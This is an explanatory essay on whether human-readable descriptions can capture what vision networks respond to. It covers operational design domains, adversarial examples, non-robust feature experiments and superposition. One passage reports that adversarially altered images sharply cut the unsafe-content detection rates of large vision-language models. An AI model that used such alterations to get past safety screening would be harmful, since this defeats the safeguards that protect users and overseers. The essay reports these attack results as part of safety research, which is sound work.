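# Can human-readable descriptions capture what a vision network responds to?

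## What it means to describe a network's sensitivities in words

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label, such as "car" or "ostrich". An object detector returns boxes around the things in the picture, with a label and a confidence score for each box. Most current classifiers and detectors are neural networks. Engineers choose a structure with a very large number of adjustable values, and a training procedure sets those values from labelled examples, so nobody writes the network's rules by hand. The finished network may work very well even though nobody, including its engineers, has a written account of what it responds to in an image.

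People who approve or restrict vision systems need an account of how the systems behave, and they usually get it in ordinary words, for example, that a system works in daylight, on dry roads, with pedestrians in view. Researchers disagree about whether such words, or any words, can cover what a vision network responds to. Some of the disagreement is about networks, but much of it arises because people expect different things from a description.

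### From pixels to an output

An image reaches the network as a long list of numbers, usually three for each pixel. The first layer multiplies these numbers by its weights (the adjustable values), adds up the products, and passes each sum through a simple function, for instance one that replaces negative values with zero. Each result is called an activation, and the part of the network that produces it is called a unit. The next layer does the same to these activations, and so on to the last layer, which produces a score for each label. One can also treat a layer's activations as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. A direction in that space is a weighted mixture of units.

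During training, an algorithm measures how far the network's output is from the correct label (the loss) and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error. Nothing in this procedure favours the evidence a person would use.

YOLO, a widely used family of detectors, divides the image into a grid. Each cell predicts boxes with confidence scores, and a further step removes redundant boxes. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built a pedestrian braking system around a YOLO detector and published the complete safety argument for it, though the system runs only in a simulator. A YOLO detector misses a pedestrian when no box around that pedestrian scores above the threshold its engineers set.

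A feature is a function of the image that a network computes and can use for its decision. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define the term broadly, as any function f from images to real numbers. Their model of a two-way classifier classifies an image x by the sign of b + Σ w_f · f(x), where w_f is the weight on feature f and b is a constant. The definition makes no distinction between a function that measures how furry an image is and one that measures a faint regularity across thousands of pixels that nobody has ever noticed.

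A network is sensitive to any change in its input that changes its output, whether or not a person would notice the change. Words express concepts, which are properties like "striped" or "partly hidden" that people can recognise and apply to new images. A network's sensitivities may not correspond to such concepts.

### A pedestrian detector with stated limits

Suppose a manufacturer declares a city car's pedestrian detector fit for "urban roads, daylight, dry or light rain, pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall". Declarations of this form are standard, and engineers call such a set of conditions an operational design domain, or ODD. FAME's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2025), an entry in a shared taxonomy for automated mobility, defines it as the conditions under which a driving automation system is specifically designed to function. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) point out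 in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency has extended the idea from cars to any AI-based system.

The 50-pixel figure comes from research benchmarks. *Hybrid Channel Based Pedestrian Detection* (2019) describes the "reasonable" subset of the Caltech pedestrian dataset as the standard test in almost all research on pedestrian detection. This subset contains people at least 50 pixels tall with at least 65% of the body visible, and *SSA-CNN* (2019) applies the same limits to a second dataset, CityPersons. The invented manufacturer uses the height limit without the visibility limit, so its declaration arguably covers a pedestrian three-quarters hidden behind a parked van.

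A height in pixels also means little without knowing the camera. The camera in SMIRK, Borg and colleagues' system, produces images 480 pixels high. Based on its stated dimensions, a 1.75-metre adult is 50 pixels tall at about 31 metres, which a car at 70 km/h covers in 1.6 seconds. SMIRK has to recognise pedestrians up to 80 metres away, where the same adult is about 20 pixels tall, so a 50-pixel minimum would remove more than half of that range.

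SMIRK's own ODD is deliberately minimal. It covers rural single-lane roads in clear daytime weather with overhead sun, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian. In these conditions, the detector may miss no more than 7% of pedestrians closer than 50 metres, and it must identify them irrespective of their appearance. The pedestrians come from the simulator's catalogue, which offers men and women in casual or business clothes, boys in jeans and a sweatshirt, and male road workers. This is a much narrower range of appearances than "irrespective of appearance" covers in ordinary English.

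### Naming, predicting and bounding

Someone who describes the detector may be making one of three claims, each stronger than the last. The weakest is a naming claim, which is that the description names something the network responds to. "The detector responds to upright human outlines" is a naming claim, and an engineer can check it by altering the outline and watching the output. A prediction claim is that a person who has read the description can say what the network will output on new images. A bounding claim is that the description marks out a set of images on which the network is reliable, for instance by missing no more than 7% of the pedestrians. The manufacturer's declaration is a bounding claim, and it is the one that other people's safety depends on.

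A declaration can make a true naming claim and a false bounding claim. Suppose the detector does respond to upright outlines, but also to a fine texture that the camera leaves along the edges of clothing, too faint for people to see. The two almost always occurred together in the training images. Then the camera supplier updates its software to compress images slightly more, which removes the texture but leaves the footage looking the same to people. On a dry road in daylight, the detector misses a woman crossing who is 120 pixels tall and whose outline is intact, because without the texture its confidence score falls just below the threshold. The declaration was right about outlines but left out the texture, which it had no word for.

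Under guidance from the University of York, developers should show that a vehicle operates safely within its defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. In the compression case, every defined condition still held, so a monitor that checked only those conditions would have detected nothing.

Claims that a description helps people predict a network's behavior are easy to overrate. If a detector finds 93% of pedestrians, a person who answers "found" every time will be right 93% of the time without reading any description. A useful test therefore has to measure whether people can predict which pedestrians the detector will miss.

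Bounding claims need some notion of coverage. Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023), in *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, interviewed 19 practitioners at five companies. One asked what the "scenario space for pedestrian children" would even be, whether to divide it by the size of the box around the child or by the surroundings, and how to know that the data held enough variety of children. Christensen and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to the connections between conditions, which can be almost impossible to define beforehand even when the range of each condition is clear. The description "daylight, light rain" covers both light rain at noon and light rain an hour before sunset, with low sun on wet asphalt.

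### Where the words come from

What a description can claim depends partly on the vocabulary available to its writer. Operational design domains (ODDs) generally draw on a fixed list. The international standard *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* sets requirements for a hierarchical taxonomy of operating conditions from which developers compose an ODD. Researchers who study the inside of networks also use fixed lists. Network Dissection compares each unit's activity with images in which people have marked objects, parts, textures and materials. Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) measures how sensitive a class prediction is to a direction that a user has defined for a concept. A concept bottleneck model predicts the listed concepts first, then its final answer.

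A fixed list has large practical advantages. Two inspectors can apply it to the same image and compare their answers, and they can count how many test images fall under each entry. But they cannot use it to describe anything it omits. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that predefined concepts are restrictive when the relevant cues are local, entangled, specific to one dataset or not fully known in advance. All four conditions would apply to the clothing texture in the example.

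Researchers can also start from the network and look for words later. Sparse autoencoders, for example, represent a layer's activations using a few active entries from a large learned dictionary. The texture might well be one of those entries, but it would appear as a collection of images with highlighted regions, and someone would still have to say what the regions have in common.

*Sparse CLIP* (2026) takes a shortcut with a model that handles both images and text by naming each feature after the words that activate it most. One of the model's features responds to pictures of British currency, buildings and food, and the words that activate it are mostly names of cities. The paper's label for this feature, "British", is an interpretation of that evidence, though a reasonable one. The naming step also relies on a fixed list, since a name can only come from the words that the researchers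 tried.

With free text, a person can describe what a network responds to without choosing from a fixed list of labels. They might write "the lower edge of a dark coat against pale paving" and qualify it at any length. These descriptions are harder to check, because two writers seldom produce the same sentence and somebody has to decide whether a new image fits it.

A writer's confidence in a description is not much of a guide to how well it fits. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) asked people to describe features from six vision models in their own words and to rate their confidence out of five. Average confidence varied little between models, from 3.38 to 3.68. DINOv2 had the highest confidence, but it ranked last on agreement between independent writers and second to last on how well the descriptions matched the images. Six models are too few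 to establish a trend, but they show that people can be confident in descriptions that fit badly.

### The 2013 paper that raised both problems

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) raised two separate problems for describing a network's sensitivities in words. The first is which parts of the network to name, and the second is how to deal with sensitivities to image changes that people can't see.

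Earlier researchers had interpreted a unit by collecting the images that activate it most. For a network trained on handwritten digits, the top images for one unit might all contain a rounded lower stroke. If φ(x) is the list of activations that image x produces in a layer, the activation of unit i is ⟨φ(x), e_i⟩, and the researcher looks for the images that maximise it. Szegedy and colleagues replaced e_i with a random direction v, which mixes all the units in the layer. The top images for these random mixtures also shared visible properties, both on digits and on AlexNet, a network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. If the top images for a random mixture look as alike as those for a unit, their similarity is poor evidence that the unit is one of the network's working parts.

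That comparison relied on looking at rows of pictures, and later work has qualified it. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites a finding that unit directions match meaningful concepts more closely than random directions do. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reports units that match the concept "tree" in networks that had not been taught that concept. Units therefore seem somewhat more meaningful than random directions, though a coherent set of top images still proves little by itself.

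The other half of the paper introduced adversarial examples. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) describe these in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* as inputs with small but intentionally worst-case changes, which lead a network to give a wrong answer with high confidence. To find one, Szegedy and colleagues took an image x and a wrong label l, and searched for the smallest change r that makes the network assign l to x + r while keeping every pixel within its legal range. Because an exact solution is hard to compute, they instead minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss on the wrong label.

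They report that this worked for every sample on every network they studied. In their AlexNet illustration, the network classified every altered photograph as "ostrich". The example closest to the pedestrian case is a yes-or-no car classifier that they trained on top of another network. It recognised the original cars but failed to recognise them after changes that people can hardly see.

Random noise reduces a network's accuracy much less than changes crafted to mislead it. On a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 1 left images of digits hardly readable, yet a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Crafted changes averaging about 0.06 brought accuracy to zero.

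The changes also partly carried over between networks. Szegedy and colleagues split the digit data into two halves and trained networks on each. Images altered to fool one network caused a 5.9% error rate in a network trained on the other half, compared with 2.4% for random noise of similar size. When they enlarged the alterations to 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise. The 43% error rate makes it unlikely that the alterations exploit the quirks of a single network. However, transfer was modest at the original size, and the experiment used small networks trained on digits.

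An altered street scene is still urban, daylit and dry, so the manufacturer's declaration doesn't exclude it. Whether it refutes the declaration depends on where such images come from. If only attackers produce them, a manufacturer may reasonably set them aside, as the automotive standard that Borg and colleagues follow does with deliberate attacks. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might be extremely improbable in ordinary data yet lie close to virtually every test image, but said they did not know how often they appear.

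### Cues without names, or names not yet found

On one view, networks rely on cues that people have no name for and perhaps never will. Ilyas and colleagues argue that training rewards only accuracy, so a classifier will use any signal that predicts the label. Training does not favor ears and tails over an equally predictive pattern that people cannot see. They attribute adversarial examples to non-robust features. These features predict the label on ordinary data, but a very small change to the input can reverse their correlation with it. Such features would be real regularities in the data, and a description built from human concepts would miss them.

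*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that merely exploit faults in one set of weights. In those cases, there may be no general feature to describe. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) asks which inscrutable features are real properties of the world that only an "alien" kind of perception can detect, and which are artifacts that, like lens flare, can help prediction without being part of the scene.

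Other researchers expect better concept methods, or better language, to supply the names. They can point to the "tree" units and to the report in *Sparse CLIP* that words and pictures agree closely for most of its features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) addresses the strongest evidence against this view. It argues that some non-robust features may be more interpretable than they appear, because they respond to small patterns that look meaningless alone but are entangled with the patterns behind robust features. If so, the clothing texture would be part of what a coat looks like, and we could describe it that way.

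In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) take an intermediate position. They consider existing words inadequate and propose coining new ones, citing a study in which four top grandmasters learned chess concepts that researchers had extracted from the program AlphaZero. They concede that existing language may be able to describe any concept, possibly at length, but object that such a description would be too unwieldy for communication.

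That concession narrows the dispute considerably. A safety inspector could accept a cumbersome description if a person could apply it to a new image and get the right answer. Grandmasters can do this with a chess position because they can see every piece. It is much harder with a texture that people cannot see, and Hewitt and colleagues themselves expect that people will not be able to reason about adversarial examples.

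## Testing whether a network uses cues that people cannot see

Nobody can find the clothing texture in the pedestrian example by looking at pictures, so an engineer who suspects such a cue needs an indirect test. Ilyas and colleagues tested whether the small changes that fool a network act on features that also help to classify unaltered images. A successful attack wouldn't be enough to show this, because it may only exploit a fault in the one network attacked. They therefore built a training set in which the labels agree only with faint changes to the images, trained a new network on it, and measured how well that network labelled ordinary images.

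### Useful and robustly useful features

The definitions apply to a two-way task in which the label y is +1 or −1, say "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". Ilyas and colleagues scale each feature f so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. They call f ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

where E is the average over images x and their labels. The product y · f(x) is positive whenever the feature and the label have the same sign, so a high average means that f predicts the label.

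To define robustness, they let an attacker add a change δ to each image, within a fixed limit. A feature is γ-robustly useful if

E[inf_δ y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

where inf_δ stands for the lowest value that any allowed change can produce on that image. A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second for every γ of zero or more.

An invented example shows how a feature can be both useful and invisible to people. Suppose that images of 32 by 32 pixels, each made up of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, contain a fixed, fine pattern of lighter and darker values. When a pedestrian is in view, every value shifts by 0.005 in the direction of the pattern, and otherwise it shifts by the same amount the other way. Each value also has unrelated variation of about 0.2, forty times the size of the shift, so nobody would see the pattern. If this variation is independent from value to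 value, averaging over all 3,072 values in the direction of the pattern shrinks it to 0.2/√3072, or about 0.0036. The sign of the average then gives the right label for about 92% of images. Dividing the average by its overall spread, 0.0062, gives a feature with a usefulness of 0.81.

Suppose the attacker can make a change of total size 0.5, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Spread evenly, this shifts each value by 0.009, which is larger than the pattern itself. The attack lowers y · f(x) by about 1.46, so the usefulness under attack is 0.81 − 1.46 = −0.65.

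A coarser feature is the contrast along the body's outline, averaged over 300 of the values. If it moves by 0.2 with the label and varies by another 0.2 for unrelated reasons, its usefulness is 0.71, and on its own it gives the right label for 84% of images. The same attacker can lower its usefulness by only 0.10, to about 0.6. Training for accuracy alone would favour the faint pattern over the outline.

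Both calculations follow a formula that Goh (2019) derives in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* for any feature that is a weighted sum of pixel values. The feature's usefulness under attack equals its ordinary usefulness minus ε · ‖a‖_* / ‖a‖_Σ, where ε limits how much an attacker can change the image, ‖a‖_* measures the size of the weights, and ‖a‖_Σ measures how much the feature varies across ordinary images. A feature is fragile when this variation is small compared with how much an attacker can change the feature.

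### Removing the fragile cues from a training set

Nobody can list the features of a real network and sort them with this formula. Ilyas and colleagues therefore used trained networks to sort the features, starting with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes.

The researchers first produced a robust model through adversarial training, which fits a network to images altered to mislead it, so that small changes no longer flip its output. For each training image x with label y, they picked another training image at random, regardless of its label, and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps until it produced nearly the same activations as x in the robust model's last layer before the output. They labeled the adjusted image y. Because the starting image was random, what remains of it cannot predict y, so only features that the robust model uses should predict the label.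 They then trained a new network on this "robustified" set using standard training.

As a control, they repeated the procedure with the activations of an ordinary network. The table gives accuracy on the original test images, first unaltered and then under attacks of two sizes.

| Training | Unaltered | Attack of size 0.25 | Attack of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
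| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, robustified set | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, control set | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the edited data gave a fairly robust network, so ordinary training does not by itself make a network fragile. The images in the control set mostly look like the random images they started from, which are unrelated to their labels. A network trained on the control set still labelled nearly 88% of real photographs correctly.

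Later work has weakened the robustness result. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, used AutoAttack, a stronger and more reliable set of attacks. Against attacks of size 0.5, their version of the robustified network kept 18.93% accuracy, close to the original figure. When they limited the change to 4/255 for every pixel value, it kept 12.37%. With a limit of 8/255, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reports 61.6% accuracy for an adversarially trained network and 2.0% for one trained on the robustified set. The editing evidently removes some fragile cues but leaves many in place.

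### Training on labels that look wrong

The relabelled set is the more direct test of whether fragile cues are useful. Ilyas and colleagues built it in four steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original images.
2. For each image, choose a target class.
3. Alter the image in 100 small steps, keeping the total change within 0.5, so that the ordinary network assigns it to the target class.
4. Store the altered image with the target class as its label.

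To a person, the images in the set look like ordinary pictures with wrong labels, such as a frog labelled "truck". Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network only on this set, then tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

They chose the targets in two ways. In the random variant, they gave each image a random target, so its visible content has almost no relation to its label. In the deterministic variant, they gave the images in each class the label of the next class in a fixed order, so every cat is labeled "deer" and every deer is labeled "dog". They ran both variants on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet photographs into nine broad animal classes.

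| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Relabelled, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Relabelled, deterministic targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The CIFAR-10 column is easier to interpret because its ten classes are equally common, so guessing gives 10% accuracy. In Restricted ImageNet, 118 of the 203 underlying ImageNet classes are dogs. If each class contributes equally to the test set, a network that always answered "dog" would score 58%. Training on either relabelled set does not teach a network to always answer "dog", but a network that happened to favour "dog" would get an inflated score.

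The random variant shows that the alterations exploit more than faults in the attacked network. If they exploited only faults, a new network trained on the altered images would learn nothing useful for real photographs and would score about 10% on them.

The deterministic variant is a stricter test because the visible content does predict the training label. Every picture of a cat, for example, is labeled "deer". A network that learned this visible rule would get almost every test image wrong. The network trained on this set got 43.7% right, so it must have used the faint cues even though the visible rule also fitted the training set. Ilyas and colleagues found that it matched only 16.2% of the shifted labels. They also made the alterations with a robust model, which should leave no strongly predictive faint cues in the set. A network trained on those images followed the visible rule, matching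 65.5% of the shifted labels and 5.8% of the true ones.

This comparison also addresses a gap in the definition of a useful, non-robust feature. Goh noticed that blending a robust, useful feature with a non-robust, useless one can produce a feature that counts as useful and non-robust, even though only the robust part is predictive. Attacking such a blend flips only the useless part, so a network trained on the deterministic set would associate the useful part with the wrong class and fail on the test images.

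The results have held up in several checks. Networks trained on the random and deterministic sets scored 55% and 44% on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set. Ilyas and colleagues also trained five network designs on the deterministic set, and the designs that learned most from it were also fooled most often by attacks on the original network. This is consistent with different networks picking up the same cues from the data. In January 2026, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reported replicating both variants on CIFAR-10.

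### Leakage and learning from mistakes

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published comments on the paper, with replies. One comment identified a weakness in the random variant. For example, a visible feature might have the value 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker might be able to change it by 0.1. Random relabelling removes the feature's correlation with the label. But altering an image towards "cat" raises the feature slightly, and altering it towards "dog" lowers it, which restores a weak correlation. The feature is robust, since a change of 0.1 cannot flip its sign, and a network can still learn from this weak correlation because there is no stronger cue of the same kind.

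Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this effect with ten features from a linear classifier, which were simple enough to verify mathematically as robust. A classifier trained on those features alone reached 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test images when it learned from the random set, and 6.81% when it learned from the deterministic set. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that total matches the Restricted ImageNet result, and Ilyas and colleagues reported 63.3% for CIFAR-10. Measured against 63.3%, leakage accounts for at least a quarter of the accuracy above chance, and the share could be larger because Goh tried only linear features. The deterministic result was below chance, so Goh found no leakage there and judged it plausible that non-robust features drive most of the accuracy networks gain from that set. Ilyas and colleagues accepted the point and said they had built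 the deterministic set partly to control for leakage.

In another comment, *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) questioned whether the alterations mattered. He briefly trained a network on CIFAR-10, until it reached 63.1% accuracy on the test images, and used it to label the training images. He then discarded every image it had labelled correctly, which left 18,768 unaltered photographs with wrong labels. A new network trained only on these reached 49.7% accuracy on the test images. Wallace concluded that the wrong labels pass on information about the network that produced them, a form of distillation.

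In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues agreed that something like this happens, but argued that it supports their case. A half-trained network might connect green backgrounds with frogs and label a horse on grass "frog". The new network would then learn the same connection, which helps on real photographs because frogs often sit on green backgrounds. Distillation can produce a useful classifier only if the features it passes on are useful. By contrast, Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, presented adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing.

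I would not call Wallace's result harmless to the test, though, since a green background is perfectly visible.

Learning from wrong labels therefore does not prove that a cue is invisible. The case for invisibility depends on both the limit on the alterations and the deterministic labels, which make the visible content misleading.

Engstrom and colleagues also clarify that they do not claim that every adversarial example comes from useful features, or that the dataset alone is responsible for adversarial examples. A network with a different design might never pick up the same cues.

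### Whether the cues stay useful under other kinds of training

All these networks learned from labelled images. Li and colleagues argue that a truly useful feature should also help networks that learn in other ways, and they tried three methods that don't use labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar activations to different versions of the same image. Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion training teaches it to remove added noise. They then trained a simple linear classifier on each network's activations and compared its accuracy with what the same method achieved on the original images.

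On CIFAR-10, the robustified images kept at least 79% of the original accuracy under all four kinds of training. The non-robust images kept 43% under contrastive learning and 31% in the worst case. On Tiny-ImageNet, a larger collection, the non-robust images kept 65% with labels and 14% with diffusion training. Attacks transferred well between networks of different designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks given different kinds of training. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one kind of training, and in that sense not real features.

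Their experiment also has limits. It used the set built by matching activations, not the relabelled set, so it does not test the deterministic result. They allowed changes of any size when making the robust images but capped them at 0.5 for the non-robust ones. Training without labels also does little to make a network preserve a faint pattern that is useful only for predicting labels. The other methods seem to have their own fragile cues. Images carrying the non-robust features of a contrastive network gave 60% accuracy under contrastive learning and 19% under training with labels.

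The objection changes little for a manufacturer, because a detector trained on labelled pedestrians can depend on the clothing texture even if a diffusion model would ignore it. The finding matters more to someone hoping to name the texture, because a cue that networks learn from only one kind of training is less likely to correspond to a property of coats that people could learn to recognise.

### Medical images

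The early experiments used everyday photographs. *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) repeated the relabelling test on five medical datasets from MedMNIST: PathMNIST (tissue slides), PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays), OctMNIST (retinal scans), OrganSMNIST (CT slices) and BreastMNIST (ultrasound). The researchers shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels, changed each pixel value by at most 4/255, and reported balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight.

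Networks trained only on the relabelled images did well above chance on all five. They scored 59.24% on PathMNIST, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST, where it gives 50%. Mouton and colleagues chose targets at random, so some of this accuracy may come from leakage. However, PneumoniaMNIST has only two classes. If the target always differed from the true class, as their description of a wholly mislabelled set implies, every image received the opposite label and the choice of target was in effect deterministic.

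They also found that adversarial training, which discourages a network from using the fragile cues, lowered accuracy on ordinary test images from 88.55% to 76.08% on PathMNIST and from 82.90% to 72.60% on OctMNIST. But the adversarially trained networks were more accurate on images with blur, noise, altered contrast or JPEG compression. Averaged over such changes, adversarial training raised accuracy from 24.89% to 45.78% on PathMNIST and from 27.72% to 60.90% on OctMNIST. PneumoniaMNIST was the exception, with no such advantage for the adversarially trained network.

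This closely resembles the pedestrian case, in which a compression update removes a texture that the detector needs. It doesn't prove that the mechanism is the same, because adversarial training changes more than a network's use of faint cues. Mouton and colleagues also did not train the ordinary networks on blurred or compressed images, which might have narrowed the gap.

### Large vision-language models

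Vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, are much larger than the networks in these experiments and learn from far more varied data, but they are still sensitive to small changes in an image. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) tested whether altered images could get past models that were screening for unsafe content. The alterations cut the average detection rate from 76.3% to 9.1% for GPT-5.5 and from 65.7% to 1.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. More reasoning does not always protect a model. In one example, GPT-5.5 resisted an altered image when it answered directly but gave the attacker's answer when it reasoned at length. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), GPT-5, Gemini and Claude models described an altered image of a panda as a dog, and an altered image of a pizza in terms of elephants.

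Image encoders show the same weakness. Many larger systems process images with the encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) found that standard CLIP encoders scored close to zero under attack, while adversarially fine-tuned versions did better. But *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) found that robust CLIP did worse than standard CLIP in most of its tests on difficult natural images, so the advantage Mouton and colleagues saw in medical images does not hold for every kind of change.

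These results show sensitivity to faint features, but they leave open whether those features also help a large model describe unaltered pictures. Ilyas and colleagues showed that such features help small classifiers label unaltered pictures. There seems to be no published relabelling test on a large vision-language model, and one would be expensive. Mouton and colleagues avoided pretrained networks because pretraining brings in features from other data, so a faithful test would require altering an enormous training set and training a new large model on it from scratch.

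Leakage might also be harder to exclude. *One Attack to Fool Them All* describes the alterations from three earlier attacks as fragmented or irregular compared with its own, whose structure is closer to that of a meaningful image. If an alteration contained a faint elephant, for example, it would be a poor example of a cue that people cannot name.

### Running the test on one's own network

To try this on the pedestrian detector, an assessor needs its weights, its training images and the means to train new networks. The published tests cover only classifiers, so the simplest approach is to cut the street scenes into windows and train a classifier to detect whether each contains a pedestrian. With two classes, the deterministic variant swaps the labels, so every altered pedestrian window is labelled "background" and every altered background window is labelled "pedestrian". A new network that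 relies on visible content will score near zero on correctly labelled windows, while one that scores above 50% has relied more on the faint cues than on the visible content. The assessor should repeat the test with alterations from a robust model to see how the score changes when the faint cues are largely missing.

An assessor who tries many training settings and reports the run that scores best on the clean test set will overstate the effect. Ilyas and colleagues reported the final result of each run. They could not use held-out relabelled images to choose when to stop training, because accuracy on those images does not predict accuracy on real ones.

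The limit on the alterations also needs checking, because the test counts a cue as fragile if a change within that limit reverses it, whether or not people can see the change. A change of 0.5 is nearly invisible in a 32-by-32 image. Ilyas and colleagues used a limit of 3 for Restricted ImageNet. For a car's camera, someone has to compare the original and altered windows to confirm that they look the same.

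If the result is clearly positive, the training images contain predictive cues that changes of that size can reverse, and the detector is sensitive to them. A declaration that mentions only outlines, lighting and weather is then incomplete. But the score does not measure how much the detector depends on such cues. A new network that scores 60% learned from data in which the faint cues had been altered to conflict with the visible ones, whereas the detector learned from data in which the two agreed.

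The test also does not identify the cue or find the pedestrians that the detector will miss. *Natural Jammers* (2026) reports that non-robust features can mislead ordinary networks on unaltered photographs, but finding such cases requires a different experiment. The assessor would learn more about the compression update by compressing the test footage and counting the missed pedestrians.

A negative result is weaker evidence, because the new network may have trained badly, or the attack may have found alterations like Nakkiran's, which fool the detector but contain nothing another network can learn. In either case, the detector could still depend on a texture that nobody has seen.

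## Finding where these cues come from and whether training removes them

An assessor who detects a hidden cue with the relabelling test still has to find its source. Researchers disagree about what causes adversarial examples, and their explanations have very different implications for how to write a description.

Ilyas and colleagues trace adversarial examples to patterns in the data. If the clothing texture is a real regularity in street footage, any network trained on that footage may learn it, and someone could in principle isolate and name it. Nakkiran showed that other adversarial examples come from faults in a particular network's weights. These faults correspond to nothing in the street, and retraining the network replaces them with different ones. Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that a network's features interfere with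 one another because it stores more of them than it has room for. In that case, naming each feature might not be enough to describe what the network responds to.

All three explanations could be true of the same network, because an attack will use whichever weakness needs the smallest change.

### Storing more features than there are dimensions

If every feature had a direction at right angles to all the others, a layer with 400 units could store only 400 features. It can store far more if the directions overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. This works because most features are absent from most images, so only a few overlapping features are active at once.

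The inner product of two directions of unit length measures their overlap. It is 0 at right angles and 1 when the directions coincide. When later layers read off a target feature, they get

a_t + Σ a_i · e_i

where a_t is the target's own activation, a_i is the activation of another feature i, and e_i is that feature's inner product with the target. The sum is the interference.

Suppose the 400-dimensional layer stores a feature for upright outlines and 2,000 others. Two random directions in 400 dimensions typically have an inner product with a magnitude of about 0.05, so let half of the others overlap the outline feature by 0.05 and half by −0.05. In an ordinary street scene, perhaps 20 of them are active at strength 1. Their contributions partly cancel, leaving interference of about 0.05 × √20, or 0.22. If a clearly visible pedestrian activates the outline feature at strength 1, the reading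 will usually be between 0.8 and 1.2, which is accurate enough to use.

Now suppose a small change to the image raises each of the 1,000 negatively overlapping features by d_i = 0.02, too little for any of them to count as present. Each lowers the outline reading by only 0.001, but the total is

Σ d_i · e_i = 1,000 × 0.02 × (−0.05) = −1

The reading falls from 1 to 0, although the outline in the picture is intact.

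How much interference helps an attacker depends on what the limit on the changes applies to. If no feature may change by more than 0.02, changing the outline feature alone would lower the reading by 0.02, so interference makes the attack fifty times stronger. If the limit instead applies to the square root of the sum of the squared changes, the thousand changes come to 0.63 by that measure. Changing the outline feature alone by that much would lower the reading by 0.63, so interference adds only about 60% to the effect.

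A network can learn to subtract a constant from each reading, which suppresses the small interference in ordinary images. Gorton and Lewis point out that this fails when an attacker coordinates many small activations. They also argue that the errors build up because one layer's corrupted activations are the next layer's inputs.

### Interventions in toy networks and in ResNet-18

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea in toy networks trained to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. A network can store more features when each one appears less often, so they controlled superposition by varying how often features appeared. They measured superposition by dividing the sum of the squared weights by the number of hidden units, which gives roughly the number of features stored per dimension.

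Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks on data in which each feature appeared in between 10% and 100% of the inputs. Attacks limited to 10% of the average input size did more damage as superposition increased, apart from a dip where the networks stored features in opposite pairs. Making features rarer also changes the test data. They argue that this change should make networks with more superposition look more robust, so it would hide the effect rather than create it.

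They then intervened in the other direction by training new networks on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. These networks stored fewer features per dimension. They were also often more robust than their level of superposition would predict, which suggests that how the features are arranged matters as well as how many there are.

The test on ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier, covered only the effect of adversarial training on superposition, not the reverse, because nobody has a way to set the amount of superposition in a real network. It compared versions of the network with different amounts of adversarial training. Superposition could not be measured directly, so the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder served as a proxy. The more robust versions had lower error for the same number of active dictionary entries.

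Adversarial training might also lower this error by making activations vary along fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct whether or not the features overlapped less. Gorton and Lewis could think of nothing except reduced overlap that would lower the error. They standardised the scale of the activations, but that would not remove a difference in how many directions the activations vary along.

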